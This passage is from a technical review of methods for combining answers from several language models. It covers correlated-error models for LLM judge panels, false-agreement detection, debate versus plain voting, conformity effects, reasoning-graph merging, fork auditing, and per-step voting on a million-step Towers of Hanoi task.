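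Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a version of this for large panels. Their judges split about evenly when the correct answer is no, but when it is yes, most of them vote the same way, which is equally likely to be yes or no. As the panel grows, the rule of answering yes whenever the vote is lopsided becomes almost infallible. A rule that assumes the judges are independent can do no better than always guessing whichever answer is more often correct.

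However, that result assumes that the user already knows what each voting pattern means. Without an answer key, the user could separate the questions with lopsided votes from those with evenly split votes, but could not tell which group's answer is yes. Assuming that judges are better than chance would not help, because these judges are not. The paper also proves a version in which each judge is slightly better than chance, and there the assumption could identify the group whose answer is yes.

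The method starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate the judges' tendencies and couplings, revises the guess, and repeats. It needs no answer key, but it needs many votes on similar questions. With ten judges, there are 45 couplings to estimate for each possible answer, and the researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabeled items per task. The judges included three Claude models, three Llama models, and two each from OpenAI and DeepSeek.

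| Task | Majority | Weighted, assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

These gains are much larger than those in Kohli's test of weighting, but not all of them come from modeling dependence. On summaries, most of the improvement over majority voting came from weights calculated by assuming independence.

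Using separate couplings for accurate and inaccurate summaries did not improve accuracy, even though the couplings were almost four times as strong overall for the accurate ones. This was the smallest benefit from separate couplings, in the case where they were expected to matter most. The model also includes only couplings between pairs of judges, so it can miss cases that mislead a whole panel together.

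A small answer key offers a safer way to discount shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses trusted examples to estimate the correlations between judges' errors, then scores each majority by its independent support. Four agreeing judges score 2 (4/√4) if their errors are independent, but only about 1.3 (4/√10) if their error correlations are 0.5, which is less than the score for three independent judges (1.7). This worked when many judges shared errors. When the shared errors were concentrated in a smaller group, counting only support from outside that group worked better. No fixed rule was best in both situations, so the paper used 100 trusted examples to choose a rule for each new dataset. On eight datasets that tested factual accuracy, this procedure selected plain majority voting every time.

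### Catching two models in the same contradiction

Gorbett and colleagues look for errors that can be detected without an answer key. They define the false-agreement rate as the share of false claims that two models both accept. Their formula from the comparison of model families gives this rate from the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the false-agreement rate is 0.5% if the errors are independent, 3.8% if their correlation is 0.5, and at most 5%, when the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors. False agreement can therefore vary tenfold for the same two error rates, and calculating it with this formula requires an answer key.

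Their label-free alternative asks models about pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "sixty-one is less than seventty-two" and "sixty-one is greater than seventy-two." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The false-agreement rate is 10%, and the shared contradictions prove that it is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this minimum the *consistency floor*.

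In this example, the other four errors are *shared flips*, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If two models both say that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two and deny that it is smaller, their answers are consistent. With the numbers hidden, those answers would look the same as the answers of two models that had the order right. No analysis of the verdicts can distinguish these cases without an assumption about which claims are true.

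The same argument shows that the verdicts cannot prove that false agreement is rare. If the two models accept a common claim in 95 of the 100 pairs, the false-agreement rate could be anywhere from 6% to 95%. The floor is also least informative for the most consistent models, because a model trained never to contradict itself will have a floor near zero no matter how often it is wrong.

In the experiments, contradictions in the models' text answers at first seemed to reveal 71–98% of false agreement. But many of the models tended to say yes to everything, and after the researchers corrected for this, the share fell to 30–78%. Among the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted, 8–37% were false on three of the four datasets, while the floor was only 2–11%.

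Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity, gave contradictory answers less often. On those three datasets, the floor revealed only 5–39% of the probes' false agreement. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which pushed them toward consistent answers.

The floor also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

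### Ranking the claims that models agree on

The consistency floor gives the minimum amount of false agreement, but it does not reveal the shared flips. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' internal activity to rank the claims both models accepted by how likely they were to be false.

They measured the detector's performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false agreement a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every false agreement above every correct one scores 1.

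The detector had an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of claims, using the simpler of two kinds of probe. Detectors trained on other datasets scored 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the type of probe. On a set of simple factual statements, the top tenth of the ranking contained 78% of the false agreements when the detector was trained on the same kind of claims, but only 38% when it was trained on other data.

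The detector needs labeled examples, so it only partly addresses the original problem. Another method ranked claims by how close either probe was to its cutoff between true and false, which required no further labels once the probes were trained. It scored 0.71 with one kind of probe and 0.77 with the other, better than the transferred detectors in both cases.

A detector that read only the better model slightly outperformed one that read both, so comparing the models mattered little. The more accurate kind of probe reached 0.90 when trained only to tell true claims from false ones, without any examples of false agreement. These errors were detectable because a model's internal activity contained information about the truth that the original reading had missed, not because two models produce a distinctive signal when they err together.

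The transferred detector also did worse than guessing in 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset, with AUROC as low as 0.11. In those cases it tended to rank correct claims as more suspicious than false ones, and a user without labels would have no way to notice this.

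## Experiments on agreement reached through debate

The detection methods above look for shared mistakes in answers that agents gave separately. In a debate, agents read one another's replies before they vote, which is meant to remove mistakes. But their votes then depend on what they read, so agreement after a debate is not the same kind of evidence as agreement among separate answers.

### How a debate runs

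Most experiments follow the protocol that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which agents answer alone, then read one another's answers and update their own. In each update, the agents are prompted to treat the others' reasoning as extra advice. After two or three rounds, a program takes the majority answer. Some versions save money by showing each agent only a few of the other replies. In others, one central agent reads all the replies and writes the new answer.

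A final vote does not show whether dissenters switched because of an argument or because they were outnumbered, and the reason can greatly affect how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose five independent agents, each right 70% of the time, answer a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely at the start. If they vote 5–0 before talking, the answer is right 98.6% of the time. If they vote 3–2 and the two dissenters then switch because they are outnumbered, the final vote is also 5–0, but the answer is right only 70% of the time.

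### Debate against a plain vote

A debate could beat a single agent because it has several agents or because they talk to each other. To separate these explanations, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a majority vote of the agents' first answers, taken before any discussion, with the vote after debate. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks covering simple arithmetic, grade-school math problems (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, identifying the most likely continuation of a text, and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The researchers tried three arrangements of debate and ran each with two, three and five rounds.

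| | One agent | Best debate variant | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven benchmarks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the two math benchmarks | 84.3% | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the other five | 67.2% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven benchmarks | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote led overall only because of the math benchmarks. On the other five, the best debate variant tied with the vote once and beat it four times, though never by more than three points. For Llama, the vote beat the best debate variant on six of the seven benchmarks. Longer debates did not help, and when every Qwen agent read every reply, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did about equally well with debate and with a vote on the two benchmarks it was tested on.

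Debate did much better when the researchers used the answer key to freeze each agent as soon as it gave a right answer. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, so the agents often found the right answer and then lost it or failed to pass it on. Another version needs no key and has each agent keep any answer that matches the majority. It reached about 76%, which is no better than voting at the start.

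### Why talking may leave belief where it was

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. The total weight after one round is 10, and an agent's new belief depends on how many of the five answers were right:

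| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.3 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 0.6. The same holds for any starting weights. If the weights are *a* for the right answer and *b* for the wrong ones, an agent that hears *n* answers expects a share a/(a + b) of them to be right, so its expected new belief is

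$$\frac{a + n\,\frac{a}{a+b}}{a+b+n} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is its current value. A particular debate can still move far toward the truth or away from it.

Although the average belief stays the same, agreement becomes weaker evidence. All five agents have now heard the same answers, so their next answers are no longer independent. In this example, the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.05. Unanimous votes become more common (12.3% instead of 8.8%) but are right less often (84% of the time instead of 88%). The majority's accuracy falls from 68.3% to 66.7%.

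A similar but much stronger effect may explain Qwen's arithmetic results. A single agent was right 81% of the time and the first vote was right 99% of the time, so the wrong answers must have been scattered. After two rounds in which all the agents read one another's responses, the vote was right 76% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if debate left the average agent about as accurate as before but led the agents to make the same mistakes.

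The result depends on symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Symmetry fails when a weak agent listens to strong ones, and the weak agent should then expect to improve. The model also assumes that agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a correct proof moves a listener no more than a lucky guess does. This is a strange assumption, since the purpose of debate is to exchange reasons. Choi and colleagues defend the model by reporting that the average accuracy of their five agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

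### A theory in which debate wins

Hu and co-authors (2025) published another theory, which takes reasons into account and reaches the opposite conclusion. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the two theories in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. In the 2025 theory, each reply comes from a hidden *concept*, roughly a way of understanding the problem. An agent reads all the replies, judges which concept best explains them, and answers accordingly.

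A reply can then carry more weight than one vote. Suppose there are two possible concepts, one true and one mistaken, with even starting odds. One agent writes a derivation that is ten times as likely under the true concept. Two others give vague wrong answers that are each twice as likely under the mistaken one. The combined odds are 10/(2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1 for the true concept, so the agents should side with the one that wrote the derivation, even though a majority vote would go 2–1 against it.

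The theory requires a *correct seed*, at least one first reply that fits the true concept better than any other concept. A group with a correct seed is provably more likely to be right in the next round than a group without one. Under further conditions, the debate's final answer is also more likely to be right than the first majority vote. The theory assumes that replies are independent once the concept is fixed, so each one counts as fresh evidence. Copies of one model that share a misconception would break that assumption. They could also give a persuasive first reply that favors the wrong concept.

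Yoa and colleagues consider the theories compatible because debate has no expected effect among symmetrical agents but helps when one reply carries recognizably better information. Which theory fits depends on how real agents respond to a correct minority, and in one test, GPT-4o mostly followed the majority. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to construct four peers' answers for the model to read. With no correct peer, GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time. One correct peer against three wrong ones raised that to only 14%, while two raised it to 61% and three to 89%.

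### When agents change their answers

Debate can make a group's vote less accurate even when the group mixes different models, which should give it the asymmetry that debate needs. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran two rounds of debate in ten groups of three, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions per benchmark in each of five runs. On common-sense questions, all ten groups voted less accurately after debate than before it, by between 0.8 and 8 points. Seven groups did worse after debate on MMLU's knowledge questions, and four did worse on GSM8K. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. The group with one model of each kind gained 5.6 points on the same questions. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

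Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising them a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these changes. The paper suggests that social pressure partly explains them. But an agent alone in its answer has a decent reason to doubt it, because lone answers are usually wrong. The agent might also have changed its answer if someone had simply asked it again.

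Hao and colleagues tested that last possibility. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those questions, the researchers ran three separate continuations from each agent's first answer. In one, the agent reconsidered alone; in another, it saw the other agents' answers; and in the third, it saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 agent-question pairs.

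| | Changed answer | Agents' accuracy on disputed questions | Majority's accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidered alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Saw others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Saw answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of answers changed when agents reconsidered alone, without seeing their peers' answers. A study without this control would have attributed those changes to conformity or persuasion. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same when the agent reconsidered alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer once the agent saw what the others had said. These switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced 316 wrong answers with other wrong ones. Agents had some ability to tell good answers from bad. Among agents with equal support for their own answer,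 those who were wrong and had a correct peer to follow switched to the right answer about nine percentage points more often than those who were correct switched to a wrong one.

Full debate made the group's majority answer no more accurate than reconsidering alone did. It turned 107 majorities from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, while using 57% more text. Seeing the other agents' reasoning was not much more helpful than seeing only their answers. Of the 487 agents that kept their answer when shown only the others' answers but changed it when shown the reasoning, 166 moved from right to wrong and 146 from wrong to right.

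To test what makes a wrong answer persuasive, the researchers paired GPT-4o with one peer that gave a fixed wrong answer, using questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78% when the peer added filler that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when it added a plausible wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was misled less often, at 20%, 12% and 37% respectively. A specific wrong argument misled both models more often than filler did, but filler was more effective than the bare answer only with GPT-4o.

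### More agreement, less accuracy

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured both accuracy and agreement, meaning the average share of agents that gave the most common answer. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model on two benchmarks, GSM-Hard (grade-school math problems with awkward numbers) and a selection of hard MMLU subjects. In one condition the agents debated for three rounds, and in another each agent revised its own answer alone.

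| | Agreement alone | Agreement in debate | Majority right, alone | Majority right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 73.0% | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 46.5% | 67.6% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 84.1% | 83.5% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |

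In the first four rows, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points, while accuracy fell or, for Llama, may not have changed. A user who trusted a panel more because it agreed more would have been misled. For Ministral on GSM-Hard, however, debate reduced both agreement and accuracy. Its agents seemed more confused than conformist, abandoning 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' work.

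In a third condition, agents saw their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard in this condition, compared with 58.8% in real debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated reasoning may have included useful arithmetic, but the result still weakens the case for debate.

Qwen's agents on MMLU corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and spoiled 12.9% of their right ones, yet the team did worse than agents working alone. The paper presents this as a puzzle and concludes that voting must have discarded the gains. But the two percentages apply to different numbers of answers. If about 60 of every 100 answers are right, the agents spoil 12.9% of 60 and correct 18.9% of 40, which is between seven and eight answers in each case. The changes roughly cancel out, much as Choi and colleagues' model predicts.

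### Giving in without dropping the premise

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may have been persuaded, or it may only be repeating what the others said. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for a difference between these two cases inside four open models. They tested the models on facts that take two steps to recall. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model first has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model answers alone, then three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again.

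At that moment, the researchers read the model's internal activity with a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that estimates which words the activity would tend to produce. They measured how often the unspoken premise was among the top 100 words or word pieces, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control. A score of 1 would mean the premise was always in the top 100 and the control never was.

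| | Gave in | Premise score of those that gave in | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Premise score, own first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents that gave in often still represented their original premise while stating an answer that did not fit it. This effect was strong in one model, weaker in two, and close to zero in Llama unless the researchers hid its first answer. In the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the smaller model returned to its original answer in 41% of tests and the larger one in 19%, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. Strengthening the original premise had no noticeable effect in Gemma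 or Llama.

Ni and Zou claim only that the model represents the premise, not that it believes it. A model may work out "Spain" from the question automatically, whatever answer it then gives. A low score also doesn't show that the model has been persuaded, because the score was near zero in three of the four models when a coordinator simply ordered them to state a given answer. In free debates, a majority vote over answers read from inside the models was no more accurate than the first-round majority of stated answers.

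The last two columns may matter more to someone designing a panel, because how often a model gives in can depend on whether the software shows it one line of text, its own first answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see that answer and on 89% when it could not.

### Silence in teams

Agents working as a team on a long task may never vote. One agent does the work, the others raise no objection, and the user takes their silence as approval. But each of the others may have stayed silent because it assumed someone else was checking, rather than because it had checked the work and found nothing wrong.

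An agent's silence is evidence that work is sound only if the agent would have spoken up about a problem. Suppose a reviewer never raises false alarms and catches 80% of flaws when it looks. If it looks half the time, it stays silent on 60% of flawed work and all sound work, so its silence favors sound work by a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. For three such reviewers acting independently, the combined ratio is 4.6. If each looks only a tenth of the time because it assumes the others will look, the combined ratio falls to 1.3, and the same three approvals provide almost no evidence.

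### Where debate has helped

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model debate MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. In 6,525 of these debates, all with open models, the group corrected 804 wrong majorities and turned 251 right ones wrong. This net gain of 8.5 percentage points over the first vote seems to contradict Choi and colleagues.

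Ties are probably part of the explanation. With three agents and up to ten options, all three can easily give different answers, and the scoring program then took whichever letter came first in the alphabet. A vote settled that way is a weak baseline. In a follow-up with reasoning models, the researchers counted ties as undecided. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 87.2% to 92.6% on the hardest MATH problems, a gain of 71 questions, at least 58 of which had no majority among the first answers. Across 12 settings, agents that revised alone scored between 1.4 and 4.8 points worse than agents that debated. When the researchers gave ties the credit that a random choice would earn, the difference ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better.

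Debate can still be useful for breaking ties. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a three-sample vote with a two-agent debate on questions that require combining facts from several passages. When all three Llama-3.1-8B samples differed, debate was right on 35% of the questions and the vote on 16%. When the samples were unanimous, debate was right on 51% and the vote on 52%. Ministral showed the same pattern less strongly. Debate also produced more text than voting, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. On GSM8K math problems, debate lowered Llama's accuracy from 83% to 61%.

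Law seems well suited to debate, because one reader can miss an exception or a second provision that decides the case. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a statement followed from given articles of the Japanese Civil Code. Three agents with different expert roles discussed each of 264 questions, either until they agreed or for a fixed time before voting.

| | Vote of three samples | Debate until agreement | Debate, then vote |
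|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The two mid-range models gained four to eight points, the strongest model gained nothing, and the weakest got worse. In one case where debate succeeded, a co-owner had paid the management costs of a property, and another co-owner then transferred their share to a third person. The question was whether the first co-owner could recover part of the costs from the new one. Article 253 makes co-owners share the costs, and Article 254 lets a co-owner enforce such a claim against a successor. A single agent answered no in all three runs, and in the runs the paper describes it considered only Article 253. The debating agents combined the two articles and correctly answered yes.

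In that case, though, the first agent joined the two articles on its first turn and the other two just agreed, so the discussion did not produce the insight. It may have come from the agent's expert role or from chance. The comparison also favors debate, because the three samples in the vote it was compared with used a temperature of 0.1, at which they would hardly differ. A vote among the three experts' first answers, before they talked, would have been a better test.

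Discussion also led agents to abandon correct answers. Article 357 requires a creditor who holds land as a pledge to pay the land's management costs, and the question was whether this holds "unless the contract provides otherwise". All three agents correctly said yes in the first round. In the second, one objected that the article contains no such exception. The other two accepted the objection, and the panel unanimously gave the wrong answer.

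For middling models, about a quarter of votes at the end of the discussion were split. Unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes 48%, which gives unanimity a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

### What the final tally leaves out

In the Article 357 case, a user shown only the final vote sees 3–0 for the wrong answer. A record of first answers would show that the agents had voted 3–0 the other way and switched after a single objection, which would be reason enough to look up the article.

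Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 questions. Debate turned six correct majority answers wrong and five wrong ones correct, so accuracy only fell from 76% to 75.5%. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%.

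From a log, a user can see how the agents voted before they influenced one another, which is the only vote to which the jury theorems' arithmetic even roughly applies. Without an answer key, the user cannot tell from the log which later changes were improvements. If each agent also records why it changed its vote, the user can see whether it cites a specific error, a provision it had missed, or only the others' agreement. A person or a program can check a specific reason, but that reason may still be wrong, as the Article 357 objection was, and it may not be why the agent actually changed its vote.

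A user who has the log should not simply go back to the first vote either, because doing so in all of Li and colleagues' 6,525 debates would have prevented the 251 losses but also undone the 804 corrections. More than half of the losses they traced began in the first round of discussion, but so did many useful changes, and the researchers found no rule based on their pre-debate tests that distinguished the two well enough to be worth using.

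The most informative thing to record is what each agent would have answered if it had reconsidered alone, but few systems do this. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, that control used about a third less text than full debate and gave the same majority accuracy, so it could have replaced the debate.

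## Experiments that combine reasoning steps instead of final answers

A vote on final answers discards almost everything the agents wrote. Agents can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons, or different answers because they disagree about a single step. Since late 2025, researchers have tried to use the reasoning steps by merging whole arguments, inspecting where arguments diverge, or voting at every step of a long task.

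### Merging twelve arguments into one graph

In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined twelve written arguments per question, three from each of four small open models. No model saw another's work, unlike in a debate.

A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, turns each argument into a graph in which every fact, inference and conclusion is a point linked back to the statements it rests on. A program then merges points that express the same step in different arguments. It finds possible matches by comparing numerical representations of the points' meanings, and a language model checks each match.

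Each merged step gets a weight. For a fact, this is the share of the twelve arguments that state it, so a fact in eight of them weighs 0.67. An inference also depends on its premises. If different arguments derive it from different sets of premises, only the best-supported set counts:

$$W(\text{step}) = \text{share of arguments stating it} \times \max_{\text{premise sets}} (\text{average weight of the premises})$$

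If eight arguments state an inference and reach it by two routes, whose premises average 0.5 and 0.3, the inference has a weight of 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. The final answer is the one with the greatest weight.

A minority answer can win under this rule. Suppose all twelve arguments start from the same fact, and seven lead to A while five lead to B. The five share one intermediate step, which weighs 5/12 = 0.42, so B weighs 5/12 × 0.42 = 0.17. The seven reach A through three different steps, the most common of which appears in three arguments and weighs 3/12 = 0.25. A therefore weighs 7/12 × 0.25 = 0.15, less than B.

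Whether A should lose is debatable. Parulekar and colleagues hold that agreement on the steps is stronger evidence than agreement on the answer alone, because wrong arguments that happen to reach the same answer rarely share steps. But self-consistency is based on nearly the opposite idea, that an answer is more credible when different chains of reasoning lead to it. Shared steps can also come from a shared misconception. In this experiment, arguments from the same model shared 36.9% of their steps, compared with 28.5% for arguments from different models.

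The averaging is also questionable. If a conclusion needs two premises with weights of 1 and 0.1, their average is 0.55, even though the argument fails if either premise is false.

### What the graph added to a vote

The test used 1,619 questions on tax law, science, medicine, short mysteries and other stories, and formal logic, with three runs of each. The comparison included two methods in which models read one another's answers. Usage is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

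| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the twelve | 69.0% | 15,800 |
| Reasoning Consensus | 69.4% | 65,100 |
| ReConcile | 69.5% | 33,600 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 70.3% | 31,600 |

Reasoning Consensus corrected 110 of the vote's wrong answers and replaced 91 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The whole net gain came from tied votes, which occurred on 5.3% of questions. On those questions, the method was 8.6 points more accurate than a random draw, which raised overall accuracy by nearly 0.5 points. On the other questions, its corrections and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

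The method did better on law, science and medicine, where it corrected 58 answers and introduced 33 new mistakes. Correct arguments in these fields tend to cite the same rules and facts. In one tax case, the twelve arguments split 6–6. The losing side had miscalculated 28% of $33,217, and only two arguments shared that wrong step. The method did worse on logic questions whose right answer was "uncertain". It corrected one answer and made nine right answers wrong, because there are many ways to argue that something does not follow.

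Taking a plain vote over more answers might have achieved the same accuracy with less computation. In one run, Reasoning Consensus with eight arguments and a plain vote over twelve answers were both 68.9% accurate. When a weaker model extracted the graphs from twelve arguments, the accuracy of Reasoning Consensus fell to 68.3%.

The graph may be more useful for understanding the reasoning than for counting votes. Eighteen student volunteers looked for the step where two answers diverged and for the main step behind the majority's answer. They were right 82% of the time whether they used the graphs or the vote's twelve written arguments, but they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graphs and 5.1 with the arguments. The study did not measure whether they could tell which answer was right.

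A heavily weighted step may still be wrong. One question asked whether Alice was related to Bob under a tax rule about nieces and nephews. Eight of the twelve arguments wrongly took Alice to be the taxpayer, so the misreading had twice the support of the correct reading. Parulekar and colleagues suggest separately checking the most heavily weighted steps, where a shared mistake does the most harm.

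In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 samples per question from a small Qwen model, divided them into 16 groups, and let each group pass part of its vote to groups that reasoned similarly. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 40.7% to 42.2%. They attribute the entire gain to how much of its vote each group kept, which depended on how much its eight answers agreed. The gain may be partly an artifact, because they counted every tied majority vote as wrong.

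### Checking the points where arguments part

In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a program that splits each argument into steps and arranges them in a tree. Arguments that begin alike share a trunk, and a new branch starts wherever a step differs enough from the existing ones. At each fork, another model, called the *auditor*, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch. It picks the branch with the better facts, logic and assumptions, rather than choosing by popularity, and moves on to the next fork. The program can also keep several branches in case an early choice was wrong.

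In one example about pizzas, the auditor rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another that added a person called Kate to the guest count. Both arguments sounded plausible as a whole, and the vote had chosen a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues trained their auditor on problems with known answers to keep it from simply siding with the majority. Each example paired a branch that led to the right answer with one that led to a wrong answer, and in some examples the right branch was not the popular one.

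Across four ways of organizing the agents and four benchmarks, the audit beat a majority vote by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Its advantage is clearest on questions where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, shown here for grade-school math:

| | Right when the majority is right | Right when only a minority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges the full arguments | 90% | 7% |
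| Model that solves the problem afresh | 77% | 35% |
| Audit of the forks | 97% | 65% |

At these rates, the audit improves on the vote if there is more than one recoverable wrong majority for every 24 correct ones. On competition problems, it recovered 82% of the wrong majorities and kept 92% of the right ones. These percentages may come from very few problems, since they match 9 out of 11 and 11 out of 12.

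Unlike the vote, the auditor was trained on known answers, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from the tree. The gain shrank with better agents, from 3.3–4.1 points with a small Llama model on grade-school math to 0.4–0.7 with Qwen-7B. An audit uses 973 tokens per question, about half as many as the model that judges full arguments, but counting votes uses none.

The auditor checks only the points where the agents' reasoning diverges, so it misses any mistake that every agent makes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot help when all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning. The audit therefore addresses only mistakes that some agents avoided, which disagreement had already exposed.

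### Voting on a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A short computer program can solve the puzzle, so the experiment tested whether a language model could follow a known procedure for that many moves without an error.

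In each call, GPT-4.1 mini received the procedure, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated the call until one answer led every other by *k* votes, then passed the position from that answer to the next step.

Suppose each call is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes. Voting always stops at a margin of k, so each step is as reliable as a majority vote with that margin. The chance that all s steps of a chain are right is that reliability raised to the power s:

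$$P_{\text{chain}} = \left(\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}\right)^s$$

At p = 0.7, a lead of three makes each step only 92.7% reliable, which would ruin a long chain, but language models are much more accurate on simple moves. If p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong winner about 99 times rarer. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps without an error is then:

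| Accuracy of one call | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 0 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 99% | about 0 | about 0 | 34% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 98% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When the model is 99.9% accurate, a lead of three takes barely more than three calls per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without error. They discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a long reply about a simple move usually contains confused reasoning.

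Passing the position accurately from one step to the next matters as much as the vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that over a million steps, the chance of a wrong vote and the loss of information between steps must each be about one in a million or less. In the Hanoi puzzle, the position is easy to pass on because a short list describes all of it.

### One bad step is enough

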